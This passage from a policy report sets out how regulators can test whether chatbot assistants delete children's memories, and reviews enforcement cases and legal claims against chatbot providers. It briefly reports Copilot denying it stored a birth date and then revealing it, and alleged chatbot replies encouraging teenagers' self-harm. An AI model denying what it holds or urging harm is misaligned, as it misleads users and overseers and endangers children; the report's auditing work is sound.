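An authority should use at least three accounts for each age it tests. It gives the **deletion account** the invented facts and later deletes them. It gives the **comparison account** the same facts but doesn't delete them, to check at each retest that the questions still work. Without this account, a model update that made the assistant less willing to discuss personal details could look like successful deletion. The **control account** has the same conversations without the facts, which shows how often the assistant guesses them correctly.

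For a general-purpose assistant, suitable registered ages for the test accounts are 13, 15 and 17, with and without a linked parent if the service offers linking. The authority should add an account with a registered age of 19 whose user mentions being 13. It should also confirm that it has the legal power to open accounts under invented identities.

The test facts need to be rare, harmless and typical of what a child might mention, such as a maths teacher's surname or a pet's name. "Has dyslexia" is a poor choice because an assistant could infer it from a request for short steps. "Had a panic attack in the pottery room" is better because the place is hard to guess. The questions mustn't give the answer away, so the tester should ask where something happened at school rather than whether the assistant remembers the pottery room. Facts about suicide or self-harm belong in a separate test because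 they can alert reviewers and trigger exceptions to normal deletion.

| Day | What the tester does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the accounts and records the age, country, plan, app version and every default setting | The results may depend on any of these |
| 1–7 | Mentions the facts in ordinary homework chats, with a few in pasted text or uploaded files | Children disclose information in all these ways |
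| 14 | Saves the memory page and a data export, then asks general, specific and indirect questions | Each method can find facts that the others miss |
| 15 | Follows the company's own instructions for deleting everything in the deletion account | The company can't then blame a missed setting |
| 17 | Repeats the checks on all three accounts | Shows whether the assistant stopped using the facts promptly |
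| 46 | Repeats them again | Shows whether any facts outlasted a 30-day deletion period |
| After any longer stated period | Repeats them again | Google, for example, needs about two months |

The data export is worth having because it may contain more than the memory page. For *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella extracted 12,112 memories from complete ChatGPT exports donated by users. OpenAI also suggests using an export to confirm which chats remain in an account.

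The tester should save the page and the export before asking anything, because the questions can add new data to the account. If the assistant gives the teacher's surname in one answer, it can draw on that new chat for the next. In ChatGPT, the tester can ask most of the questions in a temporary chat, which can use existing memories without creating or updating any. The tester can then ask a smaller set in ordinary chats, and should delete those chats before the next round.

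Each question needs several attempts, in separate chats. In the audit, ChatGPT revealed 71.1% of the facts at least once, but only 35% of its answers to specific questions were correct. Indirect requests are also worth trying, because Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when the researchers asked directly, then revealed it in response to an indirect prompt.

People who don't know which account an answer came from should score the results, using rules the authority set in advance. They should also count confident wrong answers, because these show how readily the assistant guesses.

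A second round should test smaller deletions, since a child is more likely to delete one embarrassing chat than everything. In ChatGPT, a separate saved memory should remain after the chat is gone. The tester can then check whether the app warns the child about this when they delete the chat.

### Recovering six of 60 facts

Suppose the tester plants 60 facts in a 14-year-old's account, deletes everything and asks about the facts again two days later. The assistant produces six of them, compared with one when the tester asks the same questions in the control account.

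The control account suggests that guessing explains about one correct answer in 60, so roughly five of the six probably came from stored information. But the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if both accounts had the same chance of producing a correct answer:

P = [C(60,6) × C(60,1) + C(60,7) × C(60,0)] ÷ C(120,7) ≈ 0.057

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k facts from n. Chance alone would give the deletion account at least six of the seven correct answers about 5.7% of the time. If the tester also counts equally uneven results in the other direction, the figure is about 11%. Researchers often require less than 5%, so the counts alone are suggestive but not conclusive.

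The content of the answers can be much stronger evidence. If each fact had 1,000 equally likely values, the chance of guessing six or more out of 60 would be about one in 20 billion. The correct answer in the control account shows that at least one fact was easier to guess than one in 1,000. The tester should therefore look at which facts the assistant recovered. The pottery room would be persuasive even if it were the only fact recovered, whereas "plays football" proves very little.

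The test also treats the 60 facts as independent, but all six could come from a single summary that survived deletion. To learn how often deletion fails, the authority needs to test more accounts, since adding facts to the same account won't help much. If two more pairs of accounts gave the same results, the combined count would be 18 of 180 against three of 180. The same calculation would then give a probability below one in 1,000, although facts from the same account would still not be fully independent.

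The retest on day 46 helps show whether deletion was slow or failed. If the six facts are gone by then, the company was slow, which may still break a promise that deleted memories would stop affecting answers. If they remain, the company has kept usable information past its own deadline and would have to show that an exception applies.

None of this shows where the six facts came from or how many real children have the same problem. It also doesn't show that the company erased the other 54.

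### What outside tests cannot reveal

An assistant can stop repeating a fact that its memory still contains. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) added a memory to Gemma 3, an open language model. Deleting an exchange's own entries reduced disclosure more than telling the model to forget the exchange did. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, because a deleted exchange may already have influenced the entries that remain. Similarly, if the chat about dyslexia led the assistant to save an instruction to use short steps, that instruction could remain after the 14-year-old deletes the chat.

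The assistant also can't access many of the copies, so questioning it won't reveal them. For example, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) still lets the company keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them. Anthropic keeps data connected with user feedback for five years, so a child who taps a thumbs-up button may cause a conversation to be kept longer. According to the FTC, Amazon kept written transcripts of children's speech to Alexa in other databases after parents had asked for deletion.

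Other companies may hold copies too. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot services, including some for education, and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. A title such as "Panic attack at school" would reveal the most sensitive part of a chat. Deleting the chat in the app wouldn't necessarily delete the tracker's copy. An authority can detect these transfers without the company's help by monitoring what the browser sends during each action, as Bekos and colleagues did.

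### Which internal records to demand

An inspector needs the company's records to check the remaining copies. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (2026) describes forgetting as an operation that several parts of a system must coordinate, so an inspector should follow a deletion request through every part.

| Record | What to ask for | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | Every place that holds a user's messages or anything made from them, including search indexes, backups, training datasets and outside companies | Whether the deletion process covers all copies |
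| Origin records | The messages behind each note, summary or inference | Whether deleting a chat can also remove what the system made from it |
| Deletion log | The time of each request, each system's confirmation, and any failures or retries | Whether deletion happened, and when |
| Retrieval log | The stored text that the application put in the context window for each answer that revealed a fact | Where the recovered fact came from |
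| Exceptions list | Copies kept for safety, legal claims, human review or feedback, with reasons and end dates | Whether each exception is genuine and limited |
| Backup records | Expiry dates and proof that the company repeated deletions after restoring a backup | Whether deleted data could return |
| Change history | Dates of changes to the model, the memory system and the account's age group | Whether the test results still describe the current service |

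If the authority can get only one of these records quickly, it should ask for the retrieval log. In the worked example, the log would show whether the six facts came from a saved memory, a summary, an old chat or a guess by the model. These logs contain personal data and need their own deletion dates, so before the first retest the authority should order the company to preserve the logs for the test accounts.

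An invented child has no right of access under the GDPR, so the authority would have to use its investigative powers to obtain these records. It could also ask real families to request copies of their data, as adult participants did in the study by Dash and colleagues.

An inspector can also use the planted facts inside the company by watching staff search every system for the invented teacher's surname. If the name turns up in supposedly de-identified data, the company has removed the link to the account but kept the child's words. The search should also use account and message numbers, because a word search will miss a fact that a summary has reworded or that is stored as an embedding. A company that can't carry out this search for a test account will struggle to show that it has deleted a real child's data.

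## What regulators have proved and ordered against chatbot providers

If the tester deletes everything and the assistant still mentions the pottery room two days later, the authority has evidence. It must also identify a law the provider has broken and a remedy that changes what happens on the 14-year-old's account. Past cases offer limited help. None of the decisions against chatbot providers below rules on whether long-term memory may be on by default for minors. An Italian court has annulled the largest fine, a British inquiry closed without a penalty, and the American cases are still allegations.

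| Case | Main legal grounds | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iruda, South Korea, 2021 | Consent, use beyond the original purpose | Found by the regulator | 103.3 million won |
| Replika, Italy, 2023 and 2025 | Lawful basis, transparency, age checks | Found by the regulator | A temporary processing ban, then €5 million |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2024 | Lawful basis, transparency, age checks, breach notice | Annulled in March 2026 | €15 million, cancelled |
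| My AI, UK, 2023–2024 | Risk assessment | Closed; provisional finding not confirmed | None |
| My AI, FTC referral, 2025 | Not published | Alleged | None |
| My AI, Utah, 2025 | Consumer protection, state privacy law | Alleged | None when filed |
| Character.AI, Kentucky, 2026 | Consumer protection, privacy, unjust enrichment | Alleged | Up to $2,000 per wilful violation sought |
| ChatGPT, ten US states, 2026 | Mainly consumer protection | Alleged | Financial penalties sought |

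### Iruda: old messages in a new product

Iruda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its developer, Scatter Lab, built it from KakaoTalk messages that people had given to two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the company trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It put another 100 million messages into a database from which Iruda selected its replies, so one person's private message could appear in a stranger's chat.

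South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation in January 2021 after complaints about Iruda's discriminatory language. Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed to "new service development" when they logged in to the older apps. The commission found this phrase too vague for users to expect that their messages would be used to build a chatbot. It also found that the company had published 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, some of which included names and locations.

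Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists Scatter Lab's collection of children's data without parental consent as a confirmed violation, and the commission's announcement supports this. Future of Privacy Forum refers only to "accusations" that the company collected information on more than 200,000 children under 14 without that consent. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had failed to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts.

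The penalty for all eight violations was 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each user whose messages trained the model. It consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won, according to a news agency report quoted in *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (Dissent, 2021).

Iruda is the closest of these cases to history recall, because Scatter Lab used old conversations in a way people hadn't expected. A provider that turns on recall for existing chats and relies on a phrase such as "improving our services" has much the same problem. But Scatter Lab moved messages into another product and showed them to strangers, while an assistant's memory normally returns the child's own words to the child.

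### Replika: an emergency ban and a later fine

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the US developer of the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately. Press tests had shown the app giving minors replies unsuitable for their age. The sign-up form asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and the app didn't block users who said they were underage. The Garante also noted that Luka couldn't rely on a contract as its lawful basis for processing minors' data, because Italian law doesn't let minors enter into such a contract.

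The Garante suspended the ban in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that, at the time of the ban, Luka had not identified a lawful basis, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. The age check Luka added later was still deficient. The Garante ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

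Replika depends heavily on remembering its users, but the Garante did not rule on what the app may remember. Luka could correct all three faults the Garante found and leave memory on. In the 2026 audit by Jarin and colleagues, Replika still revealed mental health information after the researchers had deleted it, and none of the three findings addresses this problem.

### OpenAI: a fine that a court annulled

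The Garante's case against OpenAI began with a data breach on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April, after OpenAI had offered to cooperate, the Garante suspended the ban and ordered several measures.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) lists the five violations it had found:

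- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the breach.
- It had not shown that it identified a lawful basis for training its models before it began.
- Its privacy policy was not transparent enough.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border processing. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still decide on violations completed before that date, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court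 disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists.

The Court of Rome did not examine OpenAI's conduct. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, pointed this out after the full grounds became available in May. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) describes the ruling as a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That description fits the fine, which OpenAI no longer has to pay, but no court has decided whether OpenAI's age checks or lawful basis were adequate. Anyone citing the ruling should check whether the Garante has appealed.

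### My AI: a closed inquiry and two American complaints

In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's privacy risks before launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. It based this view mainly on Snap's own impact assessment. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop processing data for My AI until it completed an adequate assessment.

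Snap revised the assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine or an order. The ICO was satisfied that the new version complied with the law and that Snap had suitable safeguards in place. The preliminary notice is therefore not a finding that Snap broke the law.

A better assessment doesn't necessarily lead to shorter storage. SOMI, a Dutch non-profit that is challenging Snap, reported in *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* (October 2026) that Snap keeps My AI conversations until users delete them and may use them to personalise advertising. SOMI cited Snap's own information for users.

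The US Federal Trade Commission announced in January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The agency cited risks and harms to young users but didn't publish the complaint, so the legal theory and evidence are unknown. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman a few days later, opposed the referral partly on free speech grounds. An assessor can check whether the Justice Department has since filed a case.

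Utah sued Snap in June 2025, alleging that the company misled families about My AI's safety and didn't give users the notice and opt-out that Utah's privacy law requires for sensitive data. The privacy claim could matter for memory because it concerns how the company handles information, not only what the chatbot writes. But an opt-out law lets the company start processing before the user objects, so it is a poor basis for requiring memory to be off by default.

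### Kentucky's claims against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. Utah had already sued over My AI, so Kentucky's suit is better described as the first state action against a company whose main product is a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes it more broadly as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

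The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint (2026) mostly concerns sexual content, self-harm and misleading safety claims, but it also has the most detailed claims about stored conversations of any of these cases. One count alleges that the company induced children to disclose names, ages, feelings and health matters, then "collected, stored, analyzed, and monetized" the conversations to improve its model and sell subscriptions. Another alleges that it processed chat logs and health-related statements without parental consent or adequate security. The complaint also alleges that the company retroactively used existing chats to adjust its model without telling users.

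The counts rest on different laws, some of which fit the claims better than others. Kentucky's consumer protection act bans unfair and deceptive practices, which is broad enough to cover all of these claims. The state's new data protection act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects data collected from children known to be under 13, so it would not cover the 14-year-old. Another count relies partly on a law about cloud services that handle pupils' data, and Character.AI can argue that a role-play app isn't such a service.

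Kentucky obtained internal company documents before it sued and agreed to keep them confidential, so it blacked out parts of the original complaint. It filed an unredacted version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the new material includes alarming replies about self-harm and eating. It is unclear how those chats came about, and the filing doesn't give every user's age.

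Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation, and the profits from the alleged conduct. It does not specifically ask for children's chats to be deleted or models to be destroyed, although it leaves room for other relief. The proposed injunction would also bind the company's successors, which matters now that Character.AI is selling its app in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from pursuing a consumer protection case, but it restricts the state's ability to collect money, so the injunction may matter more than the penalties.

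The company has said it prioritises users' safety. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a separate suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, according to Horwitz, so no court will rule in that case on whether the allegations were true.

### The suits of 2026 and the FTC's inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Oregon sued in November, according to *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026).

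These cases mainly concern what ChatGPT told users and what OpenAI told the public. The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice, in addition to their claims about sycophancy. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents that state's suit as a deception case. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

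The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A settlement could include a memory default, even though the suits aren't about one. Florida has gone much further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the October suits, so OpenAI has good reason to take even broad consumer protection claims seriously.

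The FTC asked about conversations more directly in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, process what users type, comply with the COPPA Rule, and "use or share personal information obtained through users' conversations". The FTC's published summary doesn't mention memory settings, though a full answer to the last question should cover them.

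The FTC conducted this inquiry under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so an order to provide information is not evidence that any of the seven companies broke the law. The FTC does not appear to have published findings or brought a case based on the companies' answers.

A separate FTC investigation could lead to enforcement. The agency confirmed the investigation in September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the agency is looking for violations of the FTC Act but has not publicly identified the conduct it is examining.

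### Why no decision covers a memory default

The regulators' decisions rest on age checks, consent, transparency, lawful basis and risk assessment rather than on long-term memory, partly because of timing. The Garante's fine against OpenAI covered violations before 15 February 2024, and OpenAI had announced its first small test of saved memories two days before that date. The findings against Luka mostly describe Replika as it was in February 2023. Regulators also tend to choose claims that are easy to prove. They can see from the sign-up page that an age check is missing, but to show that a memory is unnecessary they have to argue about its purpose and examine the company's systems.

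Neither an authority nor a provider can therefore cite a chatbot decision on whether having memory on by default is lawful. The larger difficulty is that a provider can lose on the familiar grounds, comply fully and keep the same default. ChatGPT now estimates users' ages and has a mode for teenagers, which both address the kind of criticism the Garante made, but in the United States memory is still on when the 14-year-old opens an account. An authority that wants to change this has to challenge the default itself.

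In a December 2022 case outside the chatbot industry, the FTC alleged that Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, had harmed children and teenagers by turning on live voice and text chat by default. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice, separate from its COPPA claims. In the settlement, Epic agreed to keep those features off for children and teenagers unless a parent or the teenage user turned them on.

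In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the app had made minors' accounts public by default. The commission found breaches of data minimisation and of the GDPR's rule on data protection by default. TikTok challenged the decision, so an authority should check the outcome of that challenge before relying on the decision. Neither case concerns memory, but both treat default settings as the company's own choice.

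### The strongest claim under US law

The simplest claim involving an 11-year-old is that the provider broke COPPA's ban on indefinite retention. If the provider knows the child's age and has no date for deleting saved memories, the authority doesn't have to prove harm. The FTC's settlements over Alexa and Edmodo support that approach. The provider's best defence is that it didn't know the child was under 13, so a saved note of the child's age could decide the case.

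COPPA doesn't cover a 14-year-old, so the FTC would have to use its general power over unfair practices. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC's case against Epic Games is the best model for such a case.

Injury is the hardest part of the test to prove. The FTC could show that stored health or family details surface in unrelated answers or emails by running tests like those in the previous section on accounts registered to teenagers. A child who doesn't know the setting exists, or can't see everything it controls, would struggle to avoid the injury. The third part is easier because the FTC has to compare having memory on by default with having it off, and doesn't have to prove that memory has no benefits. If memory is off at first, a child who wants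 help with the same maths topic next week can still turn it on, so very little of the benefit is lost.

The provider would answer that live chat exposed Fortnite players to strangers, while only the user and the company can see an assistant's memory. It would also cite its controls and its public explanations of memory. It could argue that the order would restrict speech, though setting a default for the use of stored data affects the content of speech less directly than banning particular answers. Because Epic settled, no court tested the FTC's theory in that case.

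A deception claim is easier to win than an unfairness claim, but it forces less change. If a company promises that deleted memories will stop affecting answers and the pottery room reappears, the FTC can compare the promise with the result. The company can then fix its deletion process or rewrite the promise, and still leave memory on by default. The FTC should therefore use deception to challenge failed deletion and unfairness to challenge the default.

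The FTC usually can't obtain a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice outside COPPA. It can obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company violates that order. States can often seek penalties without an earlier order, as Kentucky has done. From 1 January, New York will have a rule on minors' personal matters from earlier sessions, and enforcing it won't require arguing that a practice is unfair.

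### The strongest claim under EU law

In the European Union, an authority should build the case on Article 25(2) of the GDPR, which requires data protection by default, and on the principle of data minimisation. It would argue that answering the 14-year-old's current question doesn't require months of earlier conversations. Adding data minimisation also raises the maximum fine. A breach of Article 25 alone carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a breach of a basic principle such as data minimisation carries up to €20 million or 4%.

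The panic attack supports a second claim under Article 9, because leaving a setting on that was already on isn't explicit consent. This claim still stands even if the provider persuades the authority that remembering a maths topic is harmless.

The provider's best defence on the merits is that memory is part of its service, so "remembering the user" is the purpose and storing conversations is necessary for it. The provider might add that TikTok's default showed children's posts to the public, while memory doesn't make conversations public. The authority can reply that Article 25(2) isn't limited to public exposure, and that a purpose that broad would justify any default.

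The Rome judgment gives providers a second defence, that the wrong authority brought the case. For ChatGPT, most cases about memory belong to the Irish commission, which is the lead authority. The court identified three exceptions: the case substantially affects people in only one member state, people's rights need urgent protection, or the lead authority decides not to handle the case. Urgent measures can last no more than three months. An Italian or French authority will usually achieve more by sending its test results to Ireland and formally objecting if the draft decision does not address the default. If a provider has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and each national authority can act on its own territory.

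The proposed EU KIDS Act may help little with this problem. SOMI reports that it would require providers to avoid chatbot designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent. That could limit some uses of memory, but a dependence test would be harder to apply than a rule on memory's default setting.

### The strongest claim under UK law

The ICO has the clearest route of the three regulators, because the Children's Code already requires providers to justify a less protective default. The ICO can ask a provider for its written justification for having memory on by default for a 14-year-old.

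The ICO would have to base the breach on Article 25 of the UK GDPR and data minimisation, and use the code to interpret them. It should avoid relying only on a poor impact assessment, because Snap could answer that criticism in the My AI case by producing a better one. A provider facing an Article 25 claim would still have to explain the setting, even if it produced a better assessment.

A child with dyslexia benefits from a saved instruction to use short steps, and the provider could offer to save that one instruction. This example is the best argument for default memory, but it doesn't justify switching on saved memories, history recall and inferred profiles together before the child has asked for anything.

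### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the authority wants to punish past conduct, stop an immediate risk or change the product.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Effect on the 14-year-old's account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | EU and UK authorities; the FTC for COPPA; states under their own laws | None directly | The provider can pay and keep the default |
| Processing ban | EU and UK authorities; US courts by injunction | Stops the assistant from using memory | Also blocks useful notes, such as "use short steps" |
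| Ordered default | EU and UK authorities; the FTC by order or settlement | Memory stays off until someone chooses it | Repeated prompts could push the child to turn it on |
| Deletion | EU and UK authorities; the FTC and US courts by order | Removes what the old default collected | The child can lose useful notes, and a legal hold may delay it |
| Outside audit | Common in FTC privacy settlements; available to the ICO; EU authorities can audit directly | Checks that the change works | Finds only what the auditor is asked to test |

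Fines have the weakest connection to memory. Scatter Lab's was very small, OpenAI's was overturned, and a provider could not have learned from either which setting to use. The Italian bans were much faster. ChatGPT's came ten days after the breach, and within two weeks OpenAI had offered to cooperate. But both bans stopped the whole service from handling people's data in Italy, which is more than a memory case needs. In an urgent case, an authority could ban only long-term memory on minors' accounts and leave the chatbot available for homework.

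In most cases involving memory, regulators should first order the provider to turn it off by default. The order should name saved memories, history recall and inferred profiles separately, because a provider could otherwise turn off saved memories and keep searching old chats. It should cover existing accounts as well as new ones, and limit how often the assistant may suggest turning memory on.

The authority should also order deletion, since changing the setting leaves the note about the panic attack in storage. The provider could show the child the saved notes and give them 30 days to keep useful ones, such as the instruction to use short steps, then delete the rest along with any inferred profile. If the provider trained a model on the data, the authority can separately consider a model destruction order.

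An outside auditor should then repeat the three-account test on each age group and report the results to the authority. The order has to give the auditor access to the retrieval logs, because testing a new account can confirm that the switch is off but not whether the provider has removed the data it collected earlier. The order should also require a new test whenever the provider replaces its memory system.
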